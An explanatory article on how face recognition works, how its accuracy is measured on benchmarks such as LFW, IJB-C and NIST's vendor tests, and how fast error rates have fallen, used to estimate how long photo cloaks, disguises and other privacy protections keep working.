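# How Fast Face Recognition Is Improving and How Long Privacy Protections Can Last

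## What it means for a privacy protection to last

Face recognition software identifies a person from a picture of their face, or checks that someone is who they claim to be. Phones use it to unlock, border agencies use it to check travellers, and police forces use it to identify people in camera footage. These systems rely on very large collections of faces. In *SoK*, a survey of tools against unwanted face recognition, Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) put the number of US residents in the FBI's database at nearly 200 million, largely because of driving-licence photographs. They also describe Clearview AI, a company that copied more than 3 billion pictures from public websites without the consent of the people in them.

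Many people would rather not turn up in such a search. They can make it less likely by altering a photograph before posting it, disguising or blurring the face, or using rules or laws to restrict access to the picture. Most of these methods work against some software at a given time. But recognition software improves from year to year, while a published photograph doesn't change and other people may have copies of it. How long a protection lasts depends a good deal on which step of the recognition process it interferes with.

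### From a photograph to a match

The software first runs a detector, usually a separate neural network, which scans the picture and marks the region around each face. If the detector finds no face, the process stops, and some protections aim to prevent detection in this way.

The software then aligns the face. It locates five landmarks (typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth) and rotates, shifts and scales the picture until the landmarks sit at fixed positions in a standard template. Finally, it crops the picture to a square, commonly 112 by 112 pixels.

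The way a photograph is prepared for a face recognition model can greatly change how well a privacy protection appears to work. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) tested photographs that carried a standard protective alteration. They first shrank the whole picture to the model's input size, as much published research does, and then repeated the test after detecting, aligning and cropping the face, as deployed systems do. The measured protection rate for the same files fell from 54.8% to 24.3%. A different alteration fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. A protection rate therefore means little without knowing how the images were prepared.

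The aligned square then goes into the recognizer, a trained model that outputs an embedding, which is a list of numbers (often 512) that stands for that face. No single number in the list corresponds to a feature such as the length of the nose. Engineers make these lists useful by adjusting the model over millions of labelled photographs until two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. Once the recognizer works, an operator can add someone who wasn't in the training photographs by computing an embedding from one clear photograph, with no further training.

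To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, most systems compute their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the lists' lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and tends to be near 0 for unrelated faces. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) describes how the process reduces a surveillance image of about 2 million pixel values to 12,544 pixels after alignment, then to 512 numbers, then to a single score.

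The system computes such a score between the new photograph and the entries in a gallery, the collection of photographs whose identities the operator already knows. It treats two faces as the same person if their score is above a threshold. The operator has to choose this threshold because the mathematics doesn't determine it. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but causes the system to miss more true ones.

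The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, the product behind the face search in the UK's Police National Database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 for people who were not.

| Threshold | Searches that missed a person in the gallery | Searches that returned someone for a person not in the gallery |
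|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

The middle column is the false negative identification rate (FNIR) and the right-hand one the false positive identification rate (FPIR). Someone hiding from a search benefits from false negatives. A threshold also works only for the recognizer it was set for. Cognitec's useful values lie below 1, while those of a rival product from the French company Idemia run into the thousands. Even with the same recognizer, the right threshold depends on how the image is prepared. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that researchers had been copying the same four thresholds from paper to paper since 2021. These let through about the intended 1% of strangers on aligned faces, but between 2.3% and 5.4% on whole images.

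### One-to-one and one-to-many

A phone that unlocks for its owner performs verification, comparing two faces to check whether they match. A police search performs identification, comparing one photograph with everything in the gallery and returning the closest entries. Wenger and colleagues treat verification as identification with a gallery of one person, which is mechanically correct. But wrong matches become more likely as the gallery grows, because every additional face is another chance for a stranger to score too high. If a recognizer wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million, the errors would hardly matter in verification. Against 180,000 photographs, it would produce at least one wrong match in about one search in six, if the errors were independent. Against 3 billion, it would produce about 3,000 wrong matches per search.

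Most people who worry about face recognition worry about identification, but researchers often report how well a protection works at verification, by checking whether an altered photograph still matches an unaltered one of the same person. A threshold that wrongly matches 1% of strangers is normal in such tests, and in a gallery of 180,000 it would return around 1,800 wrong faces. Nobody would run a search that way, so the reported protection rate does not directly show a person's chance of avoiding identification.

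### What the protections rely on

A cloak is a small change to the pixels of a photograph, meant to mislead a face recognizer without people noticing. Fawkes, a free tool from 2020 with more than 500,000 downloads, made the idea popular, and researchers still develop new versions; *AuraMask* (2026) builds the change into decorative image filters. Developers tune a cloak against the recognizers available to them, so it works against others, including future ones, only if they make the same mistake. If a cloaked picture is stored in a gallery under the person's name, its embedding is wrong and later camera images fail to match it. If someone searches with a cloaked picture, the gallery may already hold an accurate embedding of the person, and the cloak has to prevent the search from matching it.

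Disguises change how a face looks before it is photographed. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of 112 methods, lists patterned spectacle frames, stickers on hats, masks, make-up and light projected onto the face. These work only if the pattern survives the lens, the sensor and image compression at whatever distance and angle the photograph is taken, and if the wearer has the disguise on every time. They can also draw attention to the wearer. Their great advantage is that the wearer can switch to a new disguise when an old one stops working, though this protects only photographs taken after the switch.

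De-identification removes or replaces the face, by blurring it, breaking it into coarse blocks or putting a synthetic face in its place. Wei and colleagues also use the word for cloaks and disguises, but the narrow sense is more useful here because removal, unlike those methods, relies on the identifying detail really being gone from the picture. Removal also has greater drawbacks, since friends can no longer recognize the person in the photograph either, and the original usually still exists somewhere.

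The remaining protections limit who can get a photograph or what they may do with it, without altering the photograph itself. Platforms try to detect scraping (automated bulk copying), account holders restrict their audience, and laws forbid certain searches. These protections depend on people and institutions to carry them out, and Wenger and colleagues report that a significant share of scraping goes undetected.

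### Four things to state before any estimate

A protection's durability is how long a stated kind of searcher fails to match the person's face. The searcher must be stated because "this cloak lasts five years" could be true of a nosy neighbour and false of an intelligence agency. Estimating durability requires four things, and European data protection law has arrived at much the same four by a different route. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued in July for public consultation, set out how to decide whether data still counts as information about an identifiable person.

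The Board's list of possible searchers includes colleagues, investigative journalists, police, foreign intelligence services, unethical companies and criminals. They differ in skill, money, what they already know and whether a law restrains them. The Board counts a legal ban as a barrier only where it actually restrains the searcher, and it does not treat a contract clause as equivalent. It also warns against relying on a searcher's lack of motivation, since motives change. According to Wenger and colleagues, however, many privacy tools assume an operator who processes millions of faces and has no special interest in the user, and will probably fail against one with such an interest.

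How long a privacy protection lasts depends partly on the searcher's tools. The gallery of identified faces matters as much as the recognizer. Even an excellent recognizer cannot name a person whose face is in no gallery, but a mediocre one may succeed if the gallery holds ten clear portraits of that person. Cloaking new photographs does little about old ones or those that friends post. The searcher's tools also include any services they can hire. Under the EDPB guidelines, if a company could easily pay a specialist to identify people, the specialist's methods count as the company's own.

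How long a protection lasts depends on the error rate at which it counts as failed. No protection brings the chance of a match to zero, and the Board asks only that the likelihood be "insignificant in reality". Somebody has to turn that into a number that fits how the searcher works. Police may search without a threshold and look through a list of the closest candidates, up to 200 of them in the set-up that the National Physical Laboratory assumed. With no threshold, the Cognitec software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, even though it missed 8.1% of them at its strictest listed setting. The 8.1% figure therefore overstates the protection against an officer who looks through such a list.

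The number of photographs also matters, because one match is enough to identify a person. Suppose a cloak defeats 90% of searches and a person has posted twenty cloaked pictures. If each picture succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all twenty stay unmatched is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12%. The results are probably not independent, since a recognizer that copes with a cloak on one picture will tend to cope with it on the next, so the true figure lies between 12% and 90%.

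How many years a protection needs to last depends on the person. A trial witness may need it for eighteen months, while a child whose parents post their photograph may need it for life. Aging offers little help. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier evidence that a system with pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognize the same person at 30. The Board expects identification to become more likely over time as techniques improve and more information becomes available, so data that was anonymous on release can become personal data again. It advises organizations to reassess the likelihood periodically.

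A usable statement of durability might be that, until 2036, a stranger who searches a gallery of scraped profile pictures with any recognizer available for download should find the protected person in fewer than one search in a hundred. People can test or dispute this claim.

### A photograph from 2020, searched in 2026

Suppose a woman posts an ordinary photograph of herself in August 2020 and someone runs it through a face search in 2026. The photograph has not changed, but the searcher can use the newest recognizer then available. If he has kept a gallery since 2020, he can recompute every embedding in it from the stored pictures.

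The difference can be large. Cognitec released version 5.5, the one in the table above, in 2020. A companion report, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), gives results on the same photographs for the Idemia recognizer that the Home Office planned to use in its Strategic Facial Matching service. That recognizer found the right person in all 3,513 searches, with no false positives. Its lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and its highest for a stranger was 3,051, so any threshold between those scores would separate the two groups without error. At a threshold of 0.90, the Cognitec software also had no false positives, but it missed the right person in roughly 285 of those searches.

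The products in that comparison come from different companies, so age is only part of the difference. The 0.90 threshold was also stricter than needed to eliminate false positives. They had already fallen to 0.2% at 0.85, so the lowest threshold with none lies between the two settings, and the fair figure for misses is between 2.6% and 8.1%. The photographs were good and unprotected. Still, the newer software could match some of the people whom the older software missed at a strict threshold, with no change to their pictures.

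A cloak would have protected the woman for less time than she might have hoped. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found it ineffective once the model trainer (the party that collects photographs and builds a recognition system from them) switched to MagFace, a recognizer from eight months later, in March 2021. The trainer can make the switch long after the user can no longer alter the picture. Face recognition was still improving in 2026. In August, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), Idemia reported over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than its own entry of the year before, in a benchmark run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

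The date of a search determines the best tool available, but some searchers use much older ones. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the Police National Database was still running the 2020 version of Cognitec's software in 2025, when the company had reached version 5.9. Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed an algorithm in 2011 and never updated it, so a weak protection could have worked against them for well over a decade. In 2025 they replaced the algorithm with their own adaptation of open-source software, and every photograph they still held became searchable with the new system.

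## Choosing a benchmark and an error measure

Predicting how long a protection will last requires a figure for how accurate face recognition is today, and the published figures vary widely. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports that a Microsoft program missed either 0.45% or 15.8% of the people it searched for in the same gallery of 12 million police photographs, depending on what counted as a miss. Using the wrong figure would misstate the program's error rate by a factor of 35.

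A benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled photographs with a rule for scoring recognizers on it. The photographs determine how hard the task is, and the rule determines which mistakes count. Both should match the search the protected person is worried about.

### News photographs and MegaFace

For years researchers compared recognizers on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a 2007 collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the photographs came from news articles. In the standard test, a program decides whether each of 6,000 pairs of photographs shows the same person, and half of the pairs do. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) reports that Facebook's DeepFace, from 2014, got 97.35% right.

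LFW is now saturated, meaning the leading recognizers all score so close to the maximum that the differences between them are noise. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) gives 99.67% for ArcFace, a widely used recognizer from 2019, and between 99.63% and 99.72% for three rivals. These scores correspond to between 17 and 22 mistakes on 6,000 pairs.

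LFW was also an easy test. If ArcFace's 20 mistakes were split evenly between same-person pairs and pairs of strangers, it wrongly matched 10 of 3,000 pairs of strangers, or one in 300, far too many for searching a large gallery. *Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models* (Labarbarie, Itier and Puech, 2025) tested LFW photographs under a stricter rule, accepting at most 0.1% of pairs of strangers. FaceNet, a 2015 design, accepted 90.96% of true pairs, ArcFace 99.06%, and AdaFace, from 2022, 99.62%, which leaves little room to measure further improvement even under this rule. Each had learned from a larger collection of photographs than the one before, so better design accounts for only part of the gain.

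MegaFace, which the University of Washington introduced in 2015, tested identification. A program had to find a second photograph of a person among up to a million pictures of other people, and its score was the share of searches that ranked the right picture first. Google's FaceNet scored 70.5% in the early rounds. In 2019 Jiankang Deng and colleagues, who developed ArcFace, scored 81.0%, then 98.35% with the same recognizer after correcting labelling errors in the data, so about nine-tenths of the apparent misses had come from those errors. MegaFace is saturated too, and the university has stopped distributing it.

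Grother and colleagues also objected that every MegaFace search was for someone in the gallery, so a developer could always return the best guess with no penalty for a wrong one. Real searches are often for people who aren't in the gallery.

### Video frames and tiny faces

A US intelligence research agency funded the IJB series, which appeared in three versions between 2015 and 2018. The series mixes still photographs with video frames, and a recognizer compares sets of images of a person instead of single pictures. Researchers usually report the share of same-person pairs a recognizer accepts when its threshold also accepts one in 10,000, or one in 100,000, pairs of different people.

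At a false match rate of one in 10,000 on IJB-C, the latest version of the benchmark, Deng and colleagues listed a true match rate of 84.0% for a strong 2018 network and 95.6% for ArcFace a year later. *FaceLiVTv2* (2026) reports 95.99% for a model designed to run on phones, so this setting leaves little room to measure further improvement. A stricter false match rate of one in 100,000 still separates recognizers. At that rate, *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* reports 90.88% for a mid-sized ArcFace network and 73.44% for a method called MixFairFace, although the two tied at 99.67% on LFW.

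TinyFace, from 2018, consists of faces that average about 20 by 16 pixels. Its creators' best method put the right person first in about 45% of searches. *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (2026) reports 75.99%, so the benchmark is still far from saturated. Looking at the top five candidates instead of only the first raises that success rate only to 79.13%.

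The rise from 45% to 76% may overstate the progress. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) reports that TinyFace scores from different papers can differ by tens of points because researchers align the faces differently. It also found that, among models of similar size, training on synthetic low-resolution faces mattered more than the design of the network. A searcher could therefore get better at recognizing tiny faces without a new kind of recognizer.

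Some scoring rules allow many false alarms. Researchers report results on SurvFace, a set of faces from surveillance cameras, at false positive identification rates (FPIRs) of 10%, 20% and 30%. At 10%, a camera network that scanned 50,000 passers-by a day would raise about 5,000 false alarms daily.

### NIST's closed tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't release its test photographs. Developers submit finished software and NIST runs it. The 2018 round covered 127 algorithms, and its main collection held 26.6 million portrait photographs of 12.3 million people, with smaller sets of webcam, press and surveillance pictures. Most academic groups and some companies did not take part, so the results represent commercial software better than they represent models that anyone can download.

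By 2018, the easiest measure on mugshots had almost no room left for improvement. The share of searches in which the best software put the right person first had risen from 95.9% in 2013 to 99.77%, in a gallery of 1.6 million. The number of remaining misses was close to the number of labelling mistakes in the data. Poorer photographs and stricter thresholds left much more room for improvement. In its August 2026 statement, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced first place in every mugshot category, including a search of 12 million people, but it gave no error rates, and a ranking alone doesn't show how often the top software would fail to identify a protected person.

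### Errors in a search, and the size of the gallery

Grother and colleagues define FNIR, the rate of missed people, and FPIR, the rate of false alarms, using three search settings: the number of people in the gallery (*N*), how far down the candidate list someone looks (*R*), and the threshold (*T*).

FNIR(*N*, *R*, *T*) = (searches for people in the gallery where the right person is outside the top *R* or scores below *T*) / (all searches for people in the gallery)

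FPIR(*N*, *T*) = (searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone at or above *T*) / (all searches for people not in the gallery)

FNIR includes every kind of failure, including crashes and faces the software never found. FPIR counts a search only once, whether it returns one wrong name or forty. Grother and colleagues report misses instead of hits because readers barely notice when the hit rate falls from 98.5% to 97%, even though the misses double.

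How fast FPIR grows with the gallery depends on the false match rate (FMR), the chance that the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers. A search for someone who isn't in the gallery comes back empty only if all *N* comparisons correctly fail. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of that is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself *N* times, so

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*

When *N* × FMR is far below 1, FPIR is roughly *N* × FMR. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of a casino with a gallery of 500 known cheats and an FMR of one in a million. One innocent visitor in 2,000 sets off an alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms. The same FMR would produce many more in a much larger gallery.

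| People in the gallery | Wrong matches per search at an FMR of one in a million | FPIR | FMR needed for an FPIR of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.05% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16% | 1 in 180 million |
| 12 million | 12 | over 99.99% | 1 in 12 billion |
| 3 billion | 3,000 | practically 100% | 1 in 3 trillion |

An FMR of one in a million is therefore too high for searching 12 million people, because a search for someone who isn't among them returns about a dozen strangers on average. At an FMR of 2 in 10 billion, the expected number of false matches per search is 12,000,000 × 0.0000000002 = 0.0024, or about one in every 400 searches.

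The formula doesn't fit all software. Some programs adjust each score according to how the photograph compares with the rest of the gallery, and others search an index without making all *N* comparisons. NIST notes that for some of these programs, FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows.

FMR also varies between demographic groups. At a threshold with a nominal FMR of 3 in 100,000, one algorithm NIST tested wrongly matched about one pair in 16,000 when both photographs showed Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about one in 72 when both showed Nigerian women over 65. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives. Doing so makes the software miss more people in every other group, so a person's chance of escaping a search depends partly on which other groups the operator considered when setting the threshold.

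### Searches with and without a human reviewer

In a rank-based search, a person looks through the most similar faces, and no threshold is applied. A threshold-based search returns only faces that score above *T*, often with nobody checking them. Grother and colleagues' results for Microsoft's program, with 12 million people in the gallery, show how much the two can differ.

| Photographs of each person in the gallery | What counted as a miss | Missed |
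|---|---|---|
| All earlier ones | Right person not in the top 50 | 0.06% |
| All earlier ones | Right person not first | 0.19% |
| One | Right person not first | 0.45% |
| One | Score below the threshold for an FPIR of 0.001 | 15.8% |

Other programs did better than Microsoft's in the last row, but the best of them still missed 10.7%.

In a rank-based search, the right photograph only has to outscore those of other people in the gallery. A threshold for an FPIR of 0.001 has to exceed the highest-scoring stranger's score in 999 of every 1,000 searches, and the most similar of 12 million strangers may be a twin or a chance lookalike. A true match from an old or badly lit photograph can rank first and still score below the threshold. Grother and colleagues report that this happened with at least 10% of the images, where the software often found the right person but with a score no better than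 a stranger's.

Larger galleries also raise error rates less in rank-based searches. As the gallery grew from 640,000 people to 12 million, the share of searches in which the best program failed to rank the right person first rose only from 0.27% to 0.45%. At an FPIR of 0.001, misses rose faster once galleries passed 3 million. Grother and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that large galleries contain relatives of the people in the searches.

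Headlines often leave out which error measure they use. In February 2023, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that Idemia had correctly matched 99.88% of 12 million faces, an error rate of 0.12%. That would be about a quarter of the best 2018 miss rate if the result is rank-based, but about a ninetieth of the best 2018 rate on the same measure if it is threshold-based at an FPIR of 0.001. Anyone using such a figure in a forecast has to find out which measure it is.

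### Which measure suits which searcher

A stalker has one or two photographs and plenty of time. He may know his target's city and rough age, which lets him discard most wrong candidates in seconds. False positives hardly hinder him, so the relevant measure is the rank-based miss rate over a long list, such as the top 50. If he uses a commercial search site, the site's own threshold may shorten the list.

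Police investigating a single crime are in much the same position, but with more staff and a better gallery. With no threshold, FPIR is 100%, because every search for someone outside the gallery still returns a full list of innocent people. Grother and colleagues point out that human reviewers make mistakes with such lists, so appearing on one doesn't always lead to identification. Someone who relies on a protection should still count appearing on the list as a failure, because only the reviewer's judgement can then prevent identification.

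An automatic camera network needs a threshold. With 50,000 faces a day and an FPIR of 0.001, staff would handle about 50 false alarms a day, and few operators would accept many more. The right measure is therefore FNIR at a low FPIR, for a gallery the size of the operator's watchlist. A watchlist of a few thousand people allows a lower threshold than a national database does, so the 10.7% figure probably overstates a person's chance of being missed. Cameras also capture the same face many times, and each frame is another chance to match. However, webcam pictures produced two to three times as many misses as mugshots in the 2018 threshold tests. NIST opened a separate test of face recognition in video in 2024, partly to measure how well developers can set a threshold to hit a chosen FPIR.

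Some offices fall between these cases, with some reviewers but not enough to check everything. Grother and colleagues imagine a passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day and whose reviewers each get through ten cases an hour. An FPIR of 0.024 would produce about 240 false alarms a day, or 24 hours of work, so the office would have to set its threshold according to how many reviewers it has.

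A cloak can succeed by one measure and fail by the other. If it lowers the true match's score below the threshold but leaves the right person at the top of the list, it protects against the camera network but not the stalker.

### How a benchmark can mislead

Labelling errors limit how low the measured error rate can go. Grother and colleagues looked at 600 pairs of photographs that one or both of the two leading programs had failed to match. About 15% showed two different people, and about 30% included a picture of a tattoo with a face in it. No recognizer could have matched those pairs correctly, so the measured miss rate could not fall below about 0.18%. Subtracting this lowers Microsoft's miss rate from 0.45% to 0.27%. Labelling errors also affected false positives. Of 330 supposed false matches at an FPIR of 0.001, about 46% were really one person under two identities, so the true rate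 was about half the stated one.

This matters more as software improves, because mistakes in the data make up a growing share of the errors. Progress then seems to stall while the recognizers are still getting better, and a forecast based on that plateau would overestimate how long a protection will last. Cleaning the data makes recognizers seem to improve even when the software hasn't changed. When NIST (2021) removed profile views, tattoos and faces on T-shirts that had got into its mugshot tests, miss rates fell for every algorithm. In August 2025 NIST paused its tests, partly to bring in new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025). Comparing results from before and after such a change needs care.

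The choice of pictures can make a test easier than the real task. For its 2014 tests, NIST filtered the photographs with a face detector, which removed many badly exposed ones. In 2018 it filtered less strictly, and the same algorithms missed roughly twice as many people across most of the range. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) excludes from its accuracy figure every image in which the detector didn't find exactly one face. NIST would count a failure to find the face as a miss.

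That paper's small gallery also makes the software look better than it would in a large search. The gallery contained 96 people from LFW, and the software correctly identified 97.0% of the test pictures of them and rejected all 4,069 strangers. That is about 390,000 comparisons of strangers without a false match. If the comparisons are independent, this result is still compatible with an FMR of up to about 8 in a million. At that rate, a search of 12 million people would return more than 90 strangers.

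Error rates also rise with the time between photographs. When Grother and colleagues searched a gallery of 3.1 million people's earliest photographs, Microsoft's program failed to rank the right person first in 0.32% of searches when the photographs were two years apart and 1.6% when they were eighteen years apart. One competitor's error rate rose from 0.94% to 11.1%. A benchmark with only recent photographs would not reveal that difference, which matters to someone whose only picture in the gallery is from their school days.

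Training overlap means that some people in the test also appear in the photographs the recognizer was trained on. Academic recognizers are trained mostly on faces scraped from the web. CASIA-WebFace, for example, has 494,414 pictures of 10,575 people, many of them famous, and LFW is full of people who were in the news. A recognizer tends to do better on faces it was trained on, so its score can overstate how well it would identify a private person whose pictures were not in the training set. But if a model trainer has already collected someone's photographs, the overlap is part of her risk, and a benchmark that removed it would underestimate that risk.

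## Measuring how fast accuracy has improved

The cleanest measurement of progress comes from a test that NIST ran twice on the same photographs, so any difference in the results comes from the software. In October 2013, developers submitted software to search a gallery of 1.6 million people. For *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (2018), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka reassembled the same images, 86% of them mugshots and the rest webcam pictures, and ran software from June 2018 on them.

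| What counted as a miss | Best software, October 2013 | Best software, June 2018 | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 13 months |
| Right person not first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 13.5 months |
| Score below the threshold for an FPIR of 0.001 | 9.7% | 1.6% | 21.5 months |

The last column is the time in which the miss rate would have halved if it had fallen at a steady pace over the 56 months:

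halving time = months × ln 2 / ln(first rate / last rate)

In the second row, 4.1 divided by 0.23 is 17.8, or 4.16 halvings, and 56 months divided by 4.16 is 13.5 months per halving. Two dates give only an average, so we can't tell from them whether the improvement was steady or came in jumps. The improvement reached most of the industry, and by 2018 at least 28 developers had software that beat the best entry of 2013.

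Accuracy improved much more slowly in the three years before that. In June 2014 NIST reported that the four research groups that had entered both its 2010 and 2013 rounds had improved their accuracy by between 10% and almost 30%. The best of them cut its error rate from 8.9% to 6.4%, a pace that would halve it in about six years. A group that improved by 10% would have needed about twenty years. The 6.4% doesn't match any 2013 figure in the table, so NIST must have measured it differently, and only the pace of improvement can be compared.

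### Results on changing photographs, 2018 to 2021

After 2018 the series is harder to interpret because NIST kept changing the photographs. Its new collection allowed searches of 12 million people and was about twice as hard as the old one. NIST (2019) compared the June and October 2018 entries on this collection. In four months the best miss rate fell from 0.45% to 0.31%, counting a miss whenever the right person wasn't the top result, and from 10.7% to 5.8% at an FPIR of 0.001.

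The second figure almost halved, but nearly all of that drop came from one company. The Japanese firm NEC went from 20.0% to 5.8%, while Microsoft went from 15.8% to 15.6% and the Chinese firm Yitu from 12.4% to 11.1%. NEC had been the leader in 2010 and 2013, and its June entry was a fast version that gave up much accuracy for speed. The four-month drop therefore reflects which version NEC submitted more than the pace of the field.

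Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (2021), found that the two best programs missed between 3% and 5% of people in the same kind of search. At least part of the drop from 5.8% came from a change in the test. One of the two programs was NEC's from October 2018, unchanged, and its miss rate fell because NIST had removed unsuitable pictures. The other came from the Chinese company SenseTime. If SenseTime's program missed 3% and NEC's missed 5%, more than two years of work had cut the best miss rate by 40%, a halving time of about three years. If their rates were closer together, progress was slower.

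NIST made other changes that interrupt the series. In December 2020 it stopped searching galleries that held several photographs of each person, because those searches took too much computation. They had produced the lowest error rates in 2018. NIST also dropped software submitted before June 2018 from its tables and added two sets of travel photographs.

These breaks make it easy to overstate the total improvement. NIST (2019) put error rates about 100 times lower than in 2010, and in *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark, coming soon*, Patrick Grother, who works on the tests, told Biometric Update that they had fallen from 30% to 0.3%. Misses fell by a factor of about 1.4 from 2010 to 2013, by 17.8 from 2013 to June 2018, and by between 1.4 and 2.1 from then to October 2018, depending on whether one corrects for labelling errors. Multiplying these published figures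 gives a smaller total improvement, a factor of roughly 35 to 50.

### The pace since 2022

More recent figures mostly come from trade news and are rarely comparable with the older ones. An undated ID Tech Wire article reports that Idemia had a miss rate of 0.16% on 1.6 million mugshots and 0.35% on visa and border photographs, at an FPIR of 0.003, which is a looser threshold than the one in the 2018 repeat. In July 2024, ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* reported a miss rate of 0.15% for NEC. Whether that improves on Idemia's 0.16% depends on the size of the gallery.

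Brendan Klare of ROC, an American company whose software NIST tests, made a more useful comparison in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (2025). Using NIST's public one-to-one results as of 1 April 2025, Klare compared the ten best programs less than three years old with the ten best older ones. The halving times below assume the two groups are three years apart, which is only roughly true.

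| Photographs | Change in errors | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | Largely unchanged | Too slow to measure |
| Border kiosk | 1.3 times fewer | About 8 years |
| Visa and border | 1.5 times fewer | About 5 years |
| Head turned more than 45 degrees | Over 3 times fewer | Under 2 years |

Only the last row is close to the pace of 2013 to 2018.

Accuracy seems to be improving faster in one-to-many searches. Klare noted that miss rates in NIST's watchlist searches, which use large mugshot galleries and a strict threshold, were still falling. They also differed much more among the top ten programs than the one-to-one results did. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security announced that it had cut visa-border errors by more than 40%. If the two entries it compared were a year apart, that would mean a halving time of 16 months or less. But this compares one company with its own earlier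 product, and a company that was behind can improve faster than the leaders.

In 2018, developers' miss rates on a single task ranged from a few tenths of one percent to over 50%, so a protected person's chance of being identified depended heavily on which software the searcher had bought. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, reported in August that the accuracy gaps were narrowing and that vendors now competed on profile views, scale and performance outside the laboratory. Klare counted dozens of suppliers in the top tier. Programs well below the top are also accurate. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, the program ranked 112th of more than 350 on border photographs missed 1.08% of true pairs when set to wrongly match one in a million pairs of strangers.

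Newcomers can also catch up quickly. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, climbed high in the one-to-many table in September 2026, soon after its first one-to-one entry. But future tables may exaggerate how much the accuracy spread between developers is narrowing. NIST has long required newcomers to do well at one-to-one matching before they enter the one-to-many test, and in October it set a new minimum accuracy for entry (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). If weak entrants never reach the table, the spread shrinks even when no one's software improves.

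### What drove the gains

Developers told NIST that the gains after 2013 came from deep convolutional neural networks, which replaced their older methods or became part of them. A convolutional network passes small filters over the picture that respond to local patterns such as edges, and later layers respond to combinations of those patterns. Engineers used to design many such measurements by hand, whereas training sets the filters automatically. The networks tolerated bad light, blur and turned heads much better than the older methods did. Microsoft's 2018 software often matched the few profile pictures that NIST had left in its frontal set by accident. Grother and colleagues also mention residual networks (ResNets), whose shortcuts between layers let engineers train much deeper networks.

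NIST also attributes some of the improvement to new loss functions, the penalties that training tries to reduce. The usual loss function gives each person in the training set a reference direction and scores a photograph against each person by the cosine of the angle between the photograph's embedding and that person's direction. The penalty becomes small once the photograph scores higher for the right person than for everyone else. This is enough to tell apart the people in the training set, but it leaves little difference in score between a true match and a lookalike who wasn't in that set.

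Margin-based losses, of which ArcFace's is the best known, make the training task harder on purpose. ArcFace adds a fixed angle *m*, usually 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees, to the angle for the right person:

loss = −ln( exp(*s* cos(θ + *m*)) / (exp(*s* cos(θ + *m*)) + Σ exp(*s* cos θⱼ)) )

Here θ is the angle to the right person's direction, the θⱼ are the angles to everyone else's, and *s* is a scaling constant. Suppose a photograph lies 40 degrees from the right person and 65 degrees from the nearest stranger. Without the margin, the scores are 0.77 and 0.42, so the recognizer already has the right answer and would learn little more from this picture. With the margin, the right person's score drops to 0.36, below the stranger's, and training continues to pull the photograph towards the right person. The margin applies only during training, but afterwards true matches tend to score well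 above strangers, as a search with a strict threshold requires.

Developers also trained recognizers on photographs of far more people. According to Grother and colleagues, early research with convolutional networks used photographs of about 10,000 people, and later work used about 10 million. That increase raises the number of possible pairs of strangers from about 50 million to about 50 trillion, so the larger set contains many more lookalikes for the recognizer to learn to tell apart.

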